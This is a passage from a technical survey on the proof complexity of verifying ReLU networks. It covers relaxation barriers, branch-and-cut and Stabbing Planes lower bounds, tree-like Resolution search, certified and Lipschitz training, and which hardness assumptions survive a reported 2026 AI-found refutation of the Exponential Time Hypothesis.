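Tighter inequalities for single neurons can also pass the barrier. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) derives such inequalities without using constraints that combine neurons. In the example, p ≤ 1 + x₂ because x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ −1, and similarly q ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding these gives y ≤ 2. The triangle relaxation does not include the inequalities for p and q because it uses only the range of x₁ + x₂, not the ranges of the separate inputs.

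*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves that multi-neuron relaxations have their own barrier. In one example, the first layer can output (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 on every output of the first layer but 0 at the midpoint. Any convex region that contains both outputs also contains the midpoint, so a relaxation that handles one layer at a time can't prove a positive lower bound, even if it treats all the layer's neurons jointly.

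Relaxations that span several layers don't remove the problem. If a relaxation covers at most a fixed fraction of the layers at once, some network makes its error arbitrarily large. A complete verifier must therefore split into cases or transform the network. Mao and colleagues, who have formalized these proofs in Lean, also show that, in the worst case over split orders, the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation never needs more cases than a single-neuron one and sometimes needs exponentially fewer. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) had already combined branch-and-bound with multi-neuron relaxations, although Mao and colleagues write that existing branch-and-bound verifiers all use single-neuron ones.

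### Cutting planes and branching on sums

To compare verifiers with Cutting Planes, we need whole-number variables. The standard encoding gives every unstable neuron an indicator d that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if not. For the first neuron of the example, the constraints are

p ≥ 0, p ≥ a, p ≤ 2d₁, p ≤ a + 2(1 − d₁).

If the indicator d₁ is 0 or 1, the constraints force p = ReLU(a). If d₁ may take any value between 0 and 1, they describe exactly the triangle relaxation, as Gokavarapu proves by eliminating d₁. Splitting on the sign of a neuron's pre-activation is the same as branching on its indicator.

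Cutting Planes proves the example with a single rounding step. Adding p ≤ 2d₁ and q ≤ 2d₂ gives y ≤ 2(d₁ + d₂). If y > 2, then d₁ + d₂ > 1, and rounding gives d₁ + d₂ ≥ 2. Both neurons are then active, so y = 2x₁ ≤ 2, a contradiction.

Some verifiers already add cuts, which are linear inequalities that every relevant solution satisfies but the relaxation does not imply. GCP-CROWN (*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, 2022) gets its cuts from a general integer programming solver, which becomes too slow on large networks. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) instead builds cuts from closed cases. If a case closes with neurons 1 and 3 both inactive, no violating input can have that combination, so d₁ + d₃ ≥ 1, the linear form of the clause "neuron 1 or neuron 3 is active",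 is a valid cut in every other branch. It can tighten the relaxation even before the verifier splits either neuron. Zhou and colleagues also try to drop neurons that were not needed to close the case, since a shorter cut excludes more combinations.

A verifier that both branches and cuts uses branch-and-cut, the main method for solving integer programs. *Stabbing Planes* (Beame, Fleming and colleagues, 2017) introduced a proof system to model this method. Each branching step in a Stabbing Planes proof can split on whether any sum of variables with integer coefficients is at most k or at least k + 1, for any integer k. A branch closes when linear programming shows that no real solution remains. In the example, we can branch on whether d₁ + d₂ is at most 1 or at least 2. The two halves of the rounding argument close these cases immediately, so the proof has two leaves instead of three.

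Beame and colleagues showed that Stabbing Planes can efficiently simulate Cutting Planes, even though Stabbing Planes proofs are trees and Cutting Planes proofs can reuse lines. A lower bound for Stabbing Planes therefore also applies to branch-and-cut with rounding cuts. *On the Power and Limitations of Branch and Cut* (Fleming, Pitassi and colleagues, 2021) gives a partial converse by turning a Stabbing Planes refutation of size s, with n variables and coefficients of size at most c, into a Cutting Planes refutation of size s(cn)^(log s). Exponential lower bounds for Cutting Planes thus carry over to Stabbing Planes proofs with coefficients up to quasi-polynomial size, but the paper left the case of larger coefficients open.

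In *Sub-Exponential Lower Bounds for Branch-and-Bound with General Disjunctions via Interpolation*, Gläser and Pfetsch (2023) removed the restriction on coefficients. Their integer programs state that a graph has both k nodes that are all connected to each other and a coloring with k − 1 colors in which connected nodes differ, which is impossible. They show how to turn a small branch-and-bound tree for such a program into a fairly small monotone circuit that distinguishes graphs with k such nodes from graphs with such a coloring. Pudlák had proved that every such circuit is large, so the tree has size at least 2^Ω(L^(1/12−ε)) for every ε > 0, where L is the length of the program. This bound grows slowly. If we ignore ε and the constant, it is only about a thousand leaves for a program of length 10¹². They also prove that, with high probability, random formulas with about log n literals per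 clause need trees of size exponential in some fixed power of n.

### From formulas to networks

No published theorem appears to settle whether any proof system for ReLU networks is automatable. The closest result concerns integer programs. *On the Complexity of Finding Shortest Variable Disjunction Branch-and-Bound Proofs* (Gläser and Pfetsch, 2022) shows that finding small trees that branch on single variables is at least as hard as finding short tree-like Resolution refutations, so the evidence against automating tree-like Resolution also applies to these trees. The paper also proves that, for n variables, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the size of the smallest tree to within a factor of 2^((1/2−ε)n) unless P = NP. This second result is less informative about automatability because it covers algorithms that run in time polynomial in the size of the program rather than the size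 of the proof.

Soltanalian's clause-counting network lets us carry such results over to ReLU networks. Splitting a neuron that belongs to a literal of xᵢ means branching on whether xᵢ is below or above ½, which resembles choosing a truth value. Without splits, the triangle relaxation bounds the output by m/3 for every formula with m clauses, because under it each clause can contribute its full 1/3 when all inputs are ½. It therefore can't prove any formula unsatisfiable.

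A small change to the network makes the match with Resolution exact. For a clause whose literals have values v₁, …, vₖ, let the network compute

2 Σ ReLU(vⱼ − ½) − ReLU(Σ vⱼ − ½).

If all inputs are 0 or 1, this is ½ for a satisfied clause and 0 for a false one. By the same rounding argument as for the original network, fractional inputs can't give a larger total over the m clauses than 0/1 inputs can. The total is therefore at most (m − ½)/2 exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

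Suppose that a verifier has fixed some signs and no clause is false. Set each decided variable to 0 or 1 and the others to ½. The triangle relaxation lets 2·ReLU(vⱼ − ½) be as large as vⱼ for an undecided literal, so every clause can still contribute ½ and the case stays open. Splitting the last neuron of a clause doesn't close it, because these points all lie on the neuron's active side. Once the fixed signs make every literal of some clause false, that clause contributes at most 0, the bound drops to (m − 1)/2, and the case closes.

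If the verifier again computes ranges only from the input box and the fixed signs, a case closes exactly when it makes a clause false. A tree of cases then corresponds to a tree-like Resolution refutation of the formula, and a run with clause learning corresponds to a general Resolution refutation, with at most a polynomial change in size. By Haken's theorem, there are robust networks for which every such run is exponentially long. The theorem of Atserias and Müller also carries over, so unless P = NP, no algorithm finds these clause-learning proofs in time polynomial in the size of the network and its shortest proof. The evidence that proofs without clause learning are hard to find rests on stronger assumptions, as it does for tree-like Resolution.

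The lower bound for Stabbing Planes transfers similarly. Any values between 0 and 1 that satisfy Σ vⱼ ≥ 1 for every clause give a point in the network's encoding. Each literal's neuron gets the indicator vⱼ and the output vⱼ/2, and each clause's last neuron gets the indicator 1 and the output Σ vⱼ − ½. This point satisfies all the relaxed constraints and gives a total of m/2, which violates the claim. A Stabbing Planes proof for the network must exclude all these points, and the same branches then refute the formula. So the networks built from random formulas need exponentially large trees even if the verifier can branch on any integer combination of neuron states and add rounding cuts.

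This argument shows that some proofs must be long, but not that short ones are hard to find. Showing that branch-and-cut on networks is not automatable would require a family of networks with the kind of gap that Göös and colleagues established for Cutting Planes.

Multi-neuron relaxations need a separate analysis. All the networks built here have one hidden layer, so the joint convex hull of all their neurons gives the exact maximum without any splits. But proving that the inequalities describing this hull are valid can be as hard as the original problem. A theorem about these relaxations would have to specify which inequalities a proof may use and how it justifies them. Like the earlier hardness results, the transfer does not cover trained networks.

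### Network depth in bounded arithmetic

*A Witnessing Duality for ReLU Network Depth* (Myrisiotis, October 2026) applies proof complexity directly to ReLU networks, though to their depth rather than their robustness. It studies how many hidden layers a network needs to compute the maximum of n inputs exactly. When all weights other than biases are integers, K hidden layers are enough if and only if n ≤ 2ᴷ, so two layers can handle four inputs but five inputs require three. With arbitrary rational weights, two hidden layers are enough for any number of inputs.

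Myrisiotis shows that, for each fixed K, a weak theory of arithmetic called VTC⁰ can prove both directions of the integer result. Proofs in VTC⁰ can use only functions that constant-depth threshold circuits compute, and the theory is the arithmetic counterpart of the propositional system TC⁰-Frege. Because the theory is so weak, its proofs yield algorithms. A proof that every network with too few layers fails somewhere gives a threshold-circuit function that takes such a network and returns an input on which the network's output is not the maximum.

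These proofs also translate into polynomial-size proofs in a propositional system with quantifiers. Myrisiotis claims no lower bound on proof length, and so does not identify any statement about networks that is hard to prove.

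## Cases in which an efficient prover exists

Hardness theorems describe the worst case for a whole proof system. A prover can still be efficient if it looks only for proofs of a restricted shape and the statement has one. The best-known example is tree-like Resolution, where a short recursive algorithm finds refutations in quasi-polynomial time.

### Searching for tree-like refutations

A tree-like refutation of a formula F ends by resolving on some variable x. The lines leading to one premise refute F with x set to false, and the lines leading to the other refute F with x set to true. If the tree has s lines, these two parts have s − 1 lines between them, so one part has fewer than s/2. de Rezende explains how Beame and Pitassi built a search on this fact. Given F and a budget s, the prover proceeds as follows:

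1. If some clause is already false, it returns that clause as the refutation.
2. Otherwise it tries each variable with each of its two values, and searches for a refutation of what remains with budget s/2.
3. When one of these searches succeeds, it gives that variable the other value and searches again with the full budget s.
4. If this also succeeds, it joins the two refutations by resolving on the variable. If not, it reports that F has no tree-like refutation of size s.

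The prover never has to go back and try another variable after step 3, even though the variable it found may not be the one at the root of the shortest refutation. Atserias and Müller note that fixing the value of a variable never makes a refutation longer and keeps a tree-like refutation tree-like. So if F has a tree-like refutation of size s, the formula in step 3 has one of size at most s.

The earlier example has the clauses x₁ ∨ x₂, ¬x₂, ¬x₁ ∨ x₃ and ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃. Setting x₂ to true violates the second clause, so the prover fixes x₂ as false. Setting x₁ to false then violates the first clause, so the prover fixes x₁ as true. Now either value of x₃ violates a clause. The resulting refutation has seven lines, the minimum.

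Let T(n, s) be the number of recursive calls for n variables and budget s. Apart from a constant,

T(n, s) ≤ 2n · T(n − 1, s/2) + T(n − 1, s).

The second term can recur at most n times before the variables run out, so halving the budget multiplies the work by at most 2n². The budget can halve only log₂ s times, which gives at most about (2n²)^(log₂ s) calls, or n^O(log s). The prover does not need to know s, because it can try s = 1, 2, 4 and so on. If s is polynomial in n, the search takes quasi-polynomial time and returns a refutation of quasi-polynomial length. De Rezende's proof that this is optimal was first stated under the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis, but it needs the randomized version because its construction uses random choices.

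The same halving argument limits how much memory a tree-like proof needs. According to *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics* (2012), a prover can carry out a proof with s lines while holding at most log₂ s + 1 clauses at a time, so ten clauses are enough for a thousand lines. The prover derives the larger part first, keeps only its last clause, and then derives the smaller part.

The search depends on having only 2n ways to begin. Carenini and de Rezende, in *On the Automatability of Tree-Like k-DNF Resolution*, credit Atserias and Bonet with extending the search to trees that branch on functions of up to k variables. The running time is then N^(ck log N), where N is the size of the formula plus its shortest proof and c is a constant. Carenini and de Rezende know of no non-trivial algorithm for most other tree-like systems. In tree-like Cutting Planes, for example, a proof can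 branch on so many inequalities that the prover can't try them all, and Göös and colleagues note that nobody has found a quasi-polynomial search for this system. The halving step fails in general Resolution, which is NP-hard to automate, because the two parts of a proof can share lines, so each can be almost as long as the whole.

### Narrow refutations

A prover can also limit the width of clauses (the number of literals in each). To find a refutation of width w, it derives every clause it can and discards those with more than w literals, until it reaches the empty clause or finds nothing new. With 100 variables there are 1,313,601 clauses of width at most 3, which a computer can handle easily, but about 2 × 10¹⁶ of width at most 10. In general the search takes time n^O(w), and Atserias and Müller note that some formulas require time n^Ω(w).

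This also gives an algorithm for formulas with short refutations, because these can be made fairly narrow. Ben-Sasson and Wigderson proved that if a formula with at most three literals per clause has a refutation of length s, it also has one of width O(√(n log s)). Trying each width in turn therefore takes time n^O(√(n log s)). For any subexponential s, this is 2^(n^(1/2+o(1))), compared with 2^n for trying every assignment. With 10,000 variables, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that is 2^100 steps instead of 2^10,000. The method can't do much better, because some formulas with short refutations still need width of about √n, as de Rezende points out.

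### Low-degree algebraic proofs

In algebraic proof systems, the degree of the polynomials plays the role of width. A Nullstellensatz refutation multiplies the given equations pᵢ = 0 by polynomials hᵢ so that Σ hᵢpᵢ = 1. If no product has degree above d, each has at most n^O(d) terms. The coefficients of the hᵢ are then the unknowns in a system of linear equations, which the prover can solve in n^O(d) time. De Rezende lists the same running time for Sherali–Adams, which uses linear programming, and for Polynomial Calculus over finite fields.

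Sum-of-Squares is more delicate. To prove that a polynomial r is never negative when the equations pᵢ = 0 hold, one writes it as

r = (a sum of squares) + Σ hᵢpᵢ.

The identity 1 − x = (1 − x)² − (x² − x) is a sum-of-squares proof that 1 − x ≥ 0 whenever x² − x = 0, that is, when x is 0 or 1. Finding such a proof of degree d in n variables is a semidefinite program of size n^O(d), and researchers often stated that the ellipsoid method solves it in time n^O(d). O'Donnell (2017), in *SOS Is Not Obviously Automatizable, Even Approximately*, pointed out that this is not obviously true, because the coefficients might be too long to write down. O'Donnell's example has a proof of degree 2, but every such proof has doubly exponential coefficients. A number of size 2^(2ⁿ) has about 2ⁿ binary digits, which for n = 50 is more than 10¹⁵.

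That example has two limitations: it has a degree-4 proof with small coefficients, and not all of its variables have to be 0 or 1. *On the Bit Complexity of Sum-of-Squares Proofs* (Raghavendra and Weitz, 2017) gives an example with neither limitation. Its system includes xᵢ² = xᵢ for every variable, and the paper constructs a polynomial that has a degree-2 proof from this system, but every such proof of degree up to √n needs doubly exponential coefficients.

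They also gave conditions under which small coefficients are enough, which cover many standard optimization problems, such as finding the largest clique in a graph. But the conditions require the system to have many solutions, whereas a verifier needs refutations of systems that have none. Bortolotti, Mastrolilli and Vargas (2025), in *On the Degree Automatability of Sum-of-Squares Proofs*, found a criterion that also covers refutations, and applied it to broad classes of constraint problems that are already solvable in polynomial time. *On the Bit Size of Sum-of-Squares Proofs for Symmetric Formulations* (2025) shows that symmetry alone does not force large coefficients when the variables have explicit bounds. In general, nobody knows whether an algorithm can find degree-d Sum-of-Squares proofs in time n^O(d). Bortolotti and colleagues add that Polynomial Calculus over the real numbers can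 also require large coefficients, as Hakoniemi discovered.

### Networks with few unstable neurons

For systems of linear inequalities, short proofs always exist, and linear programming finds them in polynomial time as Farkas certificates. A robustness claim reduces to this case if every neuron is stable in the region or if the triangle relaxation proves the claim without any splits. For a network with c classes, the verifier solves c − 1 linear programs, one for each wrong class.

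With k unstable neurons, 2ᵏ linear programs per wrong class are enough, one for each combination of signs. That is 1,024 for ten unstable neurons and about a million for twenty, however many stable neurons the network has. The running time is polynomial as long as k grows no faster than the logarithm of the network's size. Deciding exactly whether a neuron deep in the network is stable is itself a verification problem, but the verifier can treat every neuron as unstable unless a quick bound shows otherwise. This may add cases but never makes the answer wrong. The number of unstable neurons also shrinks with ε, because fewer neurons change sign over a smaller region, so the same network can be easy to verify for small perturbations and hard for larger ones.

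### Networks with few inputs

Many sign patterns may be impossible because the neurons share their inputs. In a network with one hidden layer and two inputs, each neuron changes sign along a line in the plane. If we draw the lines one at a time, the k-th line crosses the earlier ones in at most k − 1 points. These points divide it into at most k pieces, and each piece cuts one region in two. Fifty neurons therefore create at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 1,276 regions, although there are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, sign patterns.

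With d inputs and n neurons the limit is

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n neurons. For fixed d this grows like nᵈ. Fifty neurons with five inputs give at most 2,369,936 regions. With fifty or more inputs the sum equals 2⁵⁰, so the method is of no use for images.

Froese and colleagues describe the algorithm for deeper networks. It stores each region as a list of linear inequalities, together with the linear function that the network computes there up to the current layer. The next layer's neurons divide each region further, and the algorithm uses linear programming to discard the pieces that have no interior. Finally, it solves one linear program per region for each condition on the output.

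Soltanalian used a related method to find the exact maximum of noisy networks with three inputs and 32 ReLUs. Such a network is linear in each region, so its maximum over the cube lies at a corner of some region, where at least three planes meet. There are 38 planes, one for each ReLU and one for each face of the cube, so checking 8,436 triples was enough, compared with about four billion sign patterns for the 32 ReLUs.

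### The tree search applied to split trees

A verifier without clause learning produces a tree of splits on the signs of neurons, which closely resembles a tree-like Resolution refutation. The Beame–Pitassi search also works on such trees under one condition. The argument below is derived from the definitions and is not a published theorem.

Let n be the number of unstable neurons, and let s be the number of leaves in the smallest split tree that proves the property. The condition is that if the verifier can close a case with some signs fixed, it can also close it with more signs fixed.

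Suppose this holds, and fix the sign of any neuron. Wherever the smallest tree splits on that neuron, keep only the branch with the chosen sign. Each remaining leaf keeps its old constraints and may gain one, so it still closes. The reduced tree therefore has at most s leaves and proves the property for the smaller region. This replaces the fact that fixing a variable never lengthens a refutation.

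Suppose the smallest split tree has s leaves. Its root splits on some neuron, and one of the two branches has at most s/2 leaves. The verifier tries fixing each neuron to each sign and searches for a tree with at most s/2 leaves. When a search succeeds, the verifier fixes that neuron to the opposite sign and continues with a limit of s leaves. Each attempt ends in a linear program, so the total time is n^O(log s) times a polynomial in the size of the network. Split trees are therefore automatable in quasi-polynomial time.

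The condition holds for leaves with Farkas certificates, because a certificate for some set of inequalities remains valid when we add more inequalities and give them multiplier 0. The condition also holds if the verifier recomputes the neurons' ranges after each split, provided that a smaller region never gets wider ranges, because a narrower range gives a smaller triangle.

A fast verifier that does not solve the linear program exactly might close a case and then fail on part of it, so the search could miss a small tree. Some of these verifiers replace the triangle's two lower edges with a single line, chosen by a rule of thumb from the neuron's range. A narrower range can then lead to a different line and a worse bound on the output. Others stop optimizing after a fixed number of steps.

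The search also needs a fixed list of possible splits. If a verifier can split on any linear inequality, as in Stabbing Planes, it cannot try them all. Clause learning lets branches share what they derive, so the halving argument fails, as it does for general Resolution.

Even where the guarantee applies, it is too weak to be practical. For 100 unstable neurons and a proof with 1,000 leaves, n^(log₂ s) is about 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰. A direct count gives about 3.5 × 10²⁰ attempts. The budget can halve nine times before it reaches a single leaf, so the verifier makes 200 × 198 × … × 184 attempts if none succeeds on the way. At a million linear programs per second, these attempts would take more than ten million years.

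If attempts succeed but don't help complete the proof, the recurrence allows about 10³⁰ steps, which is no better than checking all 2¹⁰⁰ sign patterns. Someone who already had the tree could check it with 1,000 short calculations. The guarantee improves on brute force mainly when a network has many unstable neurons but a very small proof. With 1,000 unstable neurons and eight leaves, the bound is about 2 × 10¹⁷ linear programs, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sign patterns.

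### Training networks to have easy proofs

Developers can try to produce a network whose properties have short proofs. The simplest proofs use interval bound propagation (IBP), which applies the interval arithmetic described earlier layer by layer. If each input xᵢ lies within rᵢ of a center cᵢ, a neuron's weighted sum lies within Σ |wᵢ|rᵢ of its value at the center. The whole calculation requires no search and takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

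How loose the IBP bounds are depends on the network's weights, not only on the function it computes. For x between −1 and 1, the network ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x + 1) always outputs 1. IBP bounds the first term between 1 and 3 and the second between 0 and 2, so it bounds the output only between −1 and 3. If a network computes the same function with a constant output of 1, the bounds are exact.

Certified training looks for weights that make such bounds tight. Ideally, training would minimize the worst error within ε of each training example, but computing that error exactly requires solving the verification problem. Adversarial training uses the worst input that an attack finds, which underestimates the error and gives no guarantee. Certified training instead minimizes an upper bound on the error, computed by a sound method such as IBP. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified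 Training* notes that IBP currently gives the best results even though its bounds are relatively loose.

The strongest methods combine both approaches. SABR runs IBP on a small box around the input that an attack found, instead of on the whole region. MTL-IBP minimizes a weighted average of the error under attack and IBP's upper bound on that error. Because SABR does not cover the whole region during training, a complete verifier still has to supply the proofs afterwards, though the training makes them easier to find.

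Certified training generally produces networks that do far worse on unmodified inputs than ordinary networks. Every method has settings that trade ordinary accuracy against certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and provably robustly. Most earlier papers reported one setting per method. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* searched for the best achievable combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy. It found that recent progress had been smaller than earlier papers suggested, especially for larger ε. SABR was generally better when ordinary accuracy was high, while MTL-IBP gave stronger guarantees.

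In principle, a network can avoid this loss and still be certified with interval bounds. In 2020, Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved a universal approximation theorem for networks that IBP can certify. For every continuous function on a closed, bounded region and every δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds on any box in the region are within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum there. So if some continuous function classifies the data robustly with a margin to spare, some network does too, and IBP can certify that network's robustness. But the theorem does not guarantee that training will find this network, and the proof builds it from a grid over the input space, so the network's size grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

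The same three researchers later proved two limits. First, for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid specification about those points that interval analysis can't prove. This is compatible with the earlier theorem, in which the network is built to suit a function picked beforehand. Here the specification is chosen after the network, to exploit its weaknesses. Second, for any radius below 1, there is a finite set of points, at distance 2 from each other, that no network with one hidden layer can classify with an interval proof of robustness at that radius. The regions around these points do not overlap, so a robust classifier exists, but an interval proof of its robustness requires more than one hidden layer.

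### Networks with limited sensitivity

Another approach limits how fast the output can change. A function is 1-Lipschitz if the Euclidean distance between any two outputs is at most the Euclidean distance between their inputs. ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, and so is multiplication by an orthogonal matrix, which only rotates or reflects. A network built entirely from such steps is therefore 1-Lipschitz.

This reduces a robustness proof to a single division. If the input moves by a distance ρ, the vector of scores moves by at most ρ, so the difference between any two scores changes by at most √2·ρ. If the winning class leads by m, no input closer than m/√2 to the original can change the decision. For example, a lead of 0.4 certifies a radius of about 0.28.

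Building the limit into the network avoids a hard problem. Froese and colleagues show that computing the exact Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can stretch distances, is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. With two hidden layers, even approximating it within a constant factor is NP-hard. (They also identify an easy case. For networks whose structure guarantees a convex output, an algorithm can compute the constant in polynomial time if distance is the sum of the absolute changes.)

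These networks also lose accuracy. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales the approach up to billions of parameters and compares its models with earlier ones on three collections of small photographs. The following figures are for some of the earlier models, in percent, with the certified radius at the top of each column:

| Data | Model | Ordinary accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
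| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | AOL Large | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | SLL X-Large | 47.8 | 36.7 | 28.3 | 22.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | BRONet | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |

Ordinary networks classify well over 95% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. The largest radius in the table is also small. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, and changing each by 2/255 moves it farther than that radius. *LipNeXt* improves on the earlier models in every comparison except CIFAR-10 at the largest radius, where AOL certifies more images but has much lower ordinary accuracy. With still larger models and extra training data, *LipNeXt*'s ordinary accuracy kept rising but its certified accuracy fell.

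More training data helps up to a point. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of work on such networks, reports that artificially generated training images add up to 8% to certified accuracy. It also cites Prach and Lampert, who found that each doubling of the training set added about 5% on CIFAR-10. At that rate, a gain of 20% requires sixteen times as much data.

Robustness without proof also takes a lot of computation. According to the same review, the CIFAR-10 network most robust to attacks withstands them on 74% of images, and training it took 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Its developers fitted a trend that levels off at about 90%, and closing the remaining gap would take on the order of 10³⁰ operations.

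## Which hardness assumptions still stand

Nearly every known theorem that rules out an efficient prover depends on an unproved conjecture. In October 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted one of the most widely used of these conjectures, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. Anthropic counts more than 800 papers that assume ETH or something stronger, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026).

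### A faster algorithm for 3-SAT

ETH states that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables. Refuting it takes an algorithm whose exponent eventually drops below every fixed fraction of n. Anthropic (2026), in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, gives one that is deterministic and also counts the satisfying assignments. An internal Claude model found it on October 16 with no human input. The counting takes time

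2^O(n log log n / √log n).

OpenAI's model found an algorithm with the same bound on the same day. Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that OpenAI's algorithm works for any fixed number of literals per clause. It therefore also refutes the strong version of ETH, which concerns longer clauses.

Both companies formalized their results in Lean. Anthropic's formal proof covers its main theorem, while OpenAI's covers a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH, with (log log n)² in place of log log n. Both companies measured running time on an idealized machine. In November, Carlos Toledo, an independent researcher, reported further checks that extend the results to a model of an ordinary computer. Simpler proofs soon followed. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass gave an elementary proof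 in 18 pages.

The exponent shrinks very slowly relative to n. Even if the hidden constant were 1, the bound would be no better than 2ⁿ for 65,536 variables, and the exponent would fall to half of n only at 2²⁵⁶ variables. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used OpenAI's parameters to calculate that the actual algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. A simpler algorithm in the main text of OpenAI's paper is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^(10¹⁰) variables, and no computer could store a formula large enough for either algorithm to do anything else.

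In theory, the result also shortens proofs. Under Cook and Reckhow's definition, a record of the algorithm's run can serve as a proof that a formula is unsatisfiable, so every unsatisfiable 3-SAT formula with n variables has a proof of size 2^o(n), though this bound is still far from polynomial. Resolution cannot match it, because Chvátal and Szemerédi proved in 1988 that resolution refutations of random formulas typically have size exponential in n.

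### The results by assumption

In the table, QP is the class of problems solvable in quasi-polynomial time, SUBEXP is the class solvable in time 2^(n^o(1)), and FPT is the class of fixed-parameter tractable problems. "Stands" means only that nobody has refuted the assumption.

| Assumption | What depends on it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | No polynomial-time automation of Resolution, Cutting Planes or Polynomial Calculus; no complete verifier that is fast on every ReLU network | Stands |
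| NP is not contained in QP, or in SUBEXP | No quasi-polynomial or subexponential automation of Resolution | Stands |
| NP ≠ coNP | Some robust networks have no short proofs of robustness | Stands |
| NP is not contained in BPP | Random noise in the weights does not make exact verification easy | Stands |
| W[P] ≠ FPT | No polynomial-time automation of tree-like Resolution | Stands |
| W[1] ≠ FPT | No fixed-parameter verifier for networks with few inputs | Stands, with less support |
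| RSA, factoring, Diffie–Hellman or Learning with Errors is hard | No automation of Extended Frege, TC⁰-Frege or constant-depth Frege | Stands |
| ETH or its randomized version | The Beame–Pitassi search is optimal; Mertz, Pitassi and Wei's bound; going through all regions is optimal for networks with few inputs | False |

The new algorithm does not weaken the assumption that factoring is hard. The best known methods for factoring an m-digit number take time exponential in roughly m^(1/3), so they were already much faster than the new algorithm would be on a formula with m or more variables.

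### Two meanings of "subexponential"

The subexponential form of Atserias and Müller's theorem uses the word in its strict sense, 2^(n^o(1)). Papers about ETH often use the same word for 2^o(n), which is a much weaker requirement. The difference is clear at n = 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, if we set all hidden constants to 1:

| Running time | Exponent when written as a power of 2 |
|---|---|
| n³ | 300 |
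| n^(log n), quasi-polynomial | 10,000 |
| 2^(n^(1/log log n)), subexponential in Atserias and Müller's sense | about 34,000 |
| 2^√n, already too slow for that class | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| The new 3-SAT algorithm | 8.4 × 10²⁹ |
| 2ⁿ, exhaustive search | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

The new algorithm divides the exponent n by a factor that grows more slowly than any power of n. Its running time therefore still exceeds 2^(n^0.99) for all large n, so it does not contradict the assumption behind the subexponential form of the theorem.

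Atserias and Müller need the stricter definition because translating another problem into 3-SAT usually makes it bigger. If a problem of size n becomes a formula with n³ variables, a running time of 2^(n^o(1)) stays in the same class, but a running time like the new algorithm's becomes worse than exhaustive search on the original problem. According to Computational Complexity, this is why the algorithm doesn't speed up the traveling salesman problem, where the best known method still takes about 2ⁿ steps.

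Neural networks have the same problem. The collision-avoidance networks of Katz and colleagues have 300 ReLUs, and 12,500 weights connect their hidden layers. A direct translation into clauses needs variables for the result of every multiplication, or 400,000 variables with 32-bit numbers. Even with a hidden constant of 1, the new bound would be about 2^391,000 steps, far more than the network's activation patterns, which number at most 2³⁰⁰.

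### Results that lost their premise

A conditional theorem remains valid if its premise is false, but it no longer establishes its conclusion. That conclusion may still be true, and in these cases nobody has found an algorithm that contradicts it.

De Rezende had used ETH to show that the Beame–Pitassi search for tree-like Resolution refutations, which takes time n^O(log n), is essentially the fastest possible. Whether a much faster search exists is now open again. Assuming the randomized version of ETH instead does not help, because a deterministic algorithm that refutes ETH also refutes the randomized version. A polynomial-time search remains unlikely, since Alekhnovich and Razborov's argument covers tree-like Resolution and requires only W[P] ≠ FPT.

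The bound of Mertz, Pitassi and Wei matters less for general Resolution, because it rules out running times only up to slightly above polynomial, while Atserias and Müller rule out all quasi-polynomial ones if NP is not contained in QP. For tree-like Resolution, the bound of Mertz, Pitassi and Wei is stronger than Alekhnovich and Razborov's, and no result in the table supersedes it.

A weaker conjecture might restore most of de Rezende's theorem. The conjecture would be that, for every δ > 0, 3-SAT with n variables and a linear number of clauses needs more than 2^(n^(1−δ)) steps. The new algorithm is too slow to contradict this conjecture. De Rezende's bound excludes running times of 2^o(log² n), which suggests that the proof turns a formula with N variables into one whose size n satisfies log² n ≈ N. If so, the weaker conjecture would exclude running times of n^((log n)^(1−2δ)). With δ =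 0.05, that is n^((log n)^0.9), nearly as strong as the original bound. This is a calculation from the form of the bound, not a published theorem.

Froese and colleagues' proof that going through all regions is essentially optimal for networks with few inputs also assumes ETH, so its conclusion no longer follows. Their W[1]-hardness result is a separate theorem that does not depend on ETH.

### Why W[1]-hardness survives

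A W[1]-hardness proof translates one problem into another and relies on no conjecture. Froese and colleagues translated the search for k mutually connected nodes, one of each color, into the verification of a network with k inputs, so a fixed-parameter verifier would give a fixed-parameter algorithm for the graph problem. Concluding that no such verifier exists requires the assumption that W[1] ≠ FPT.

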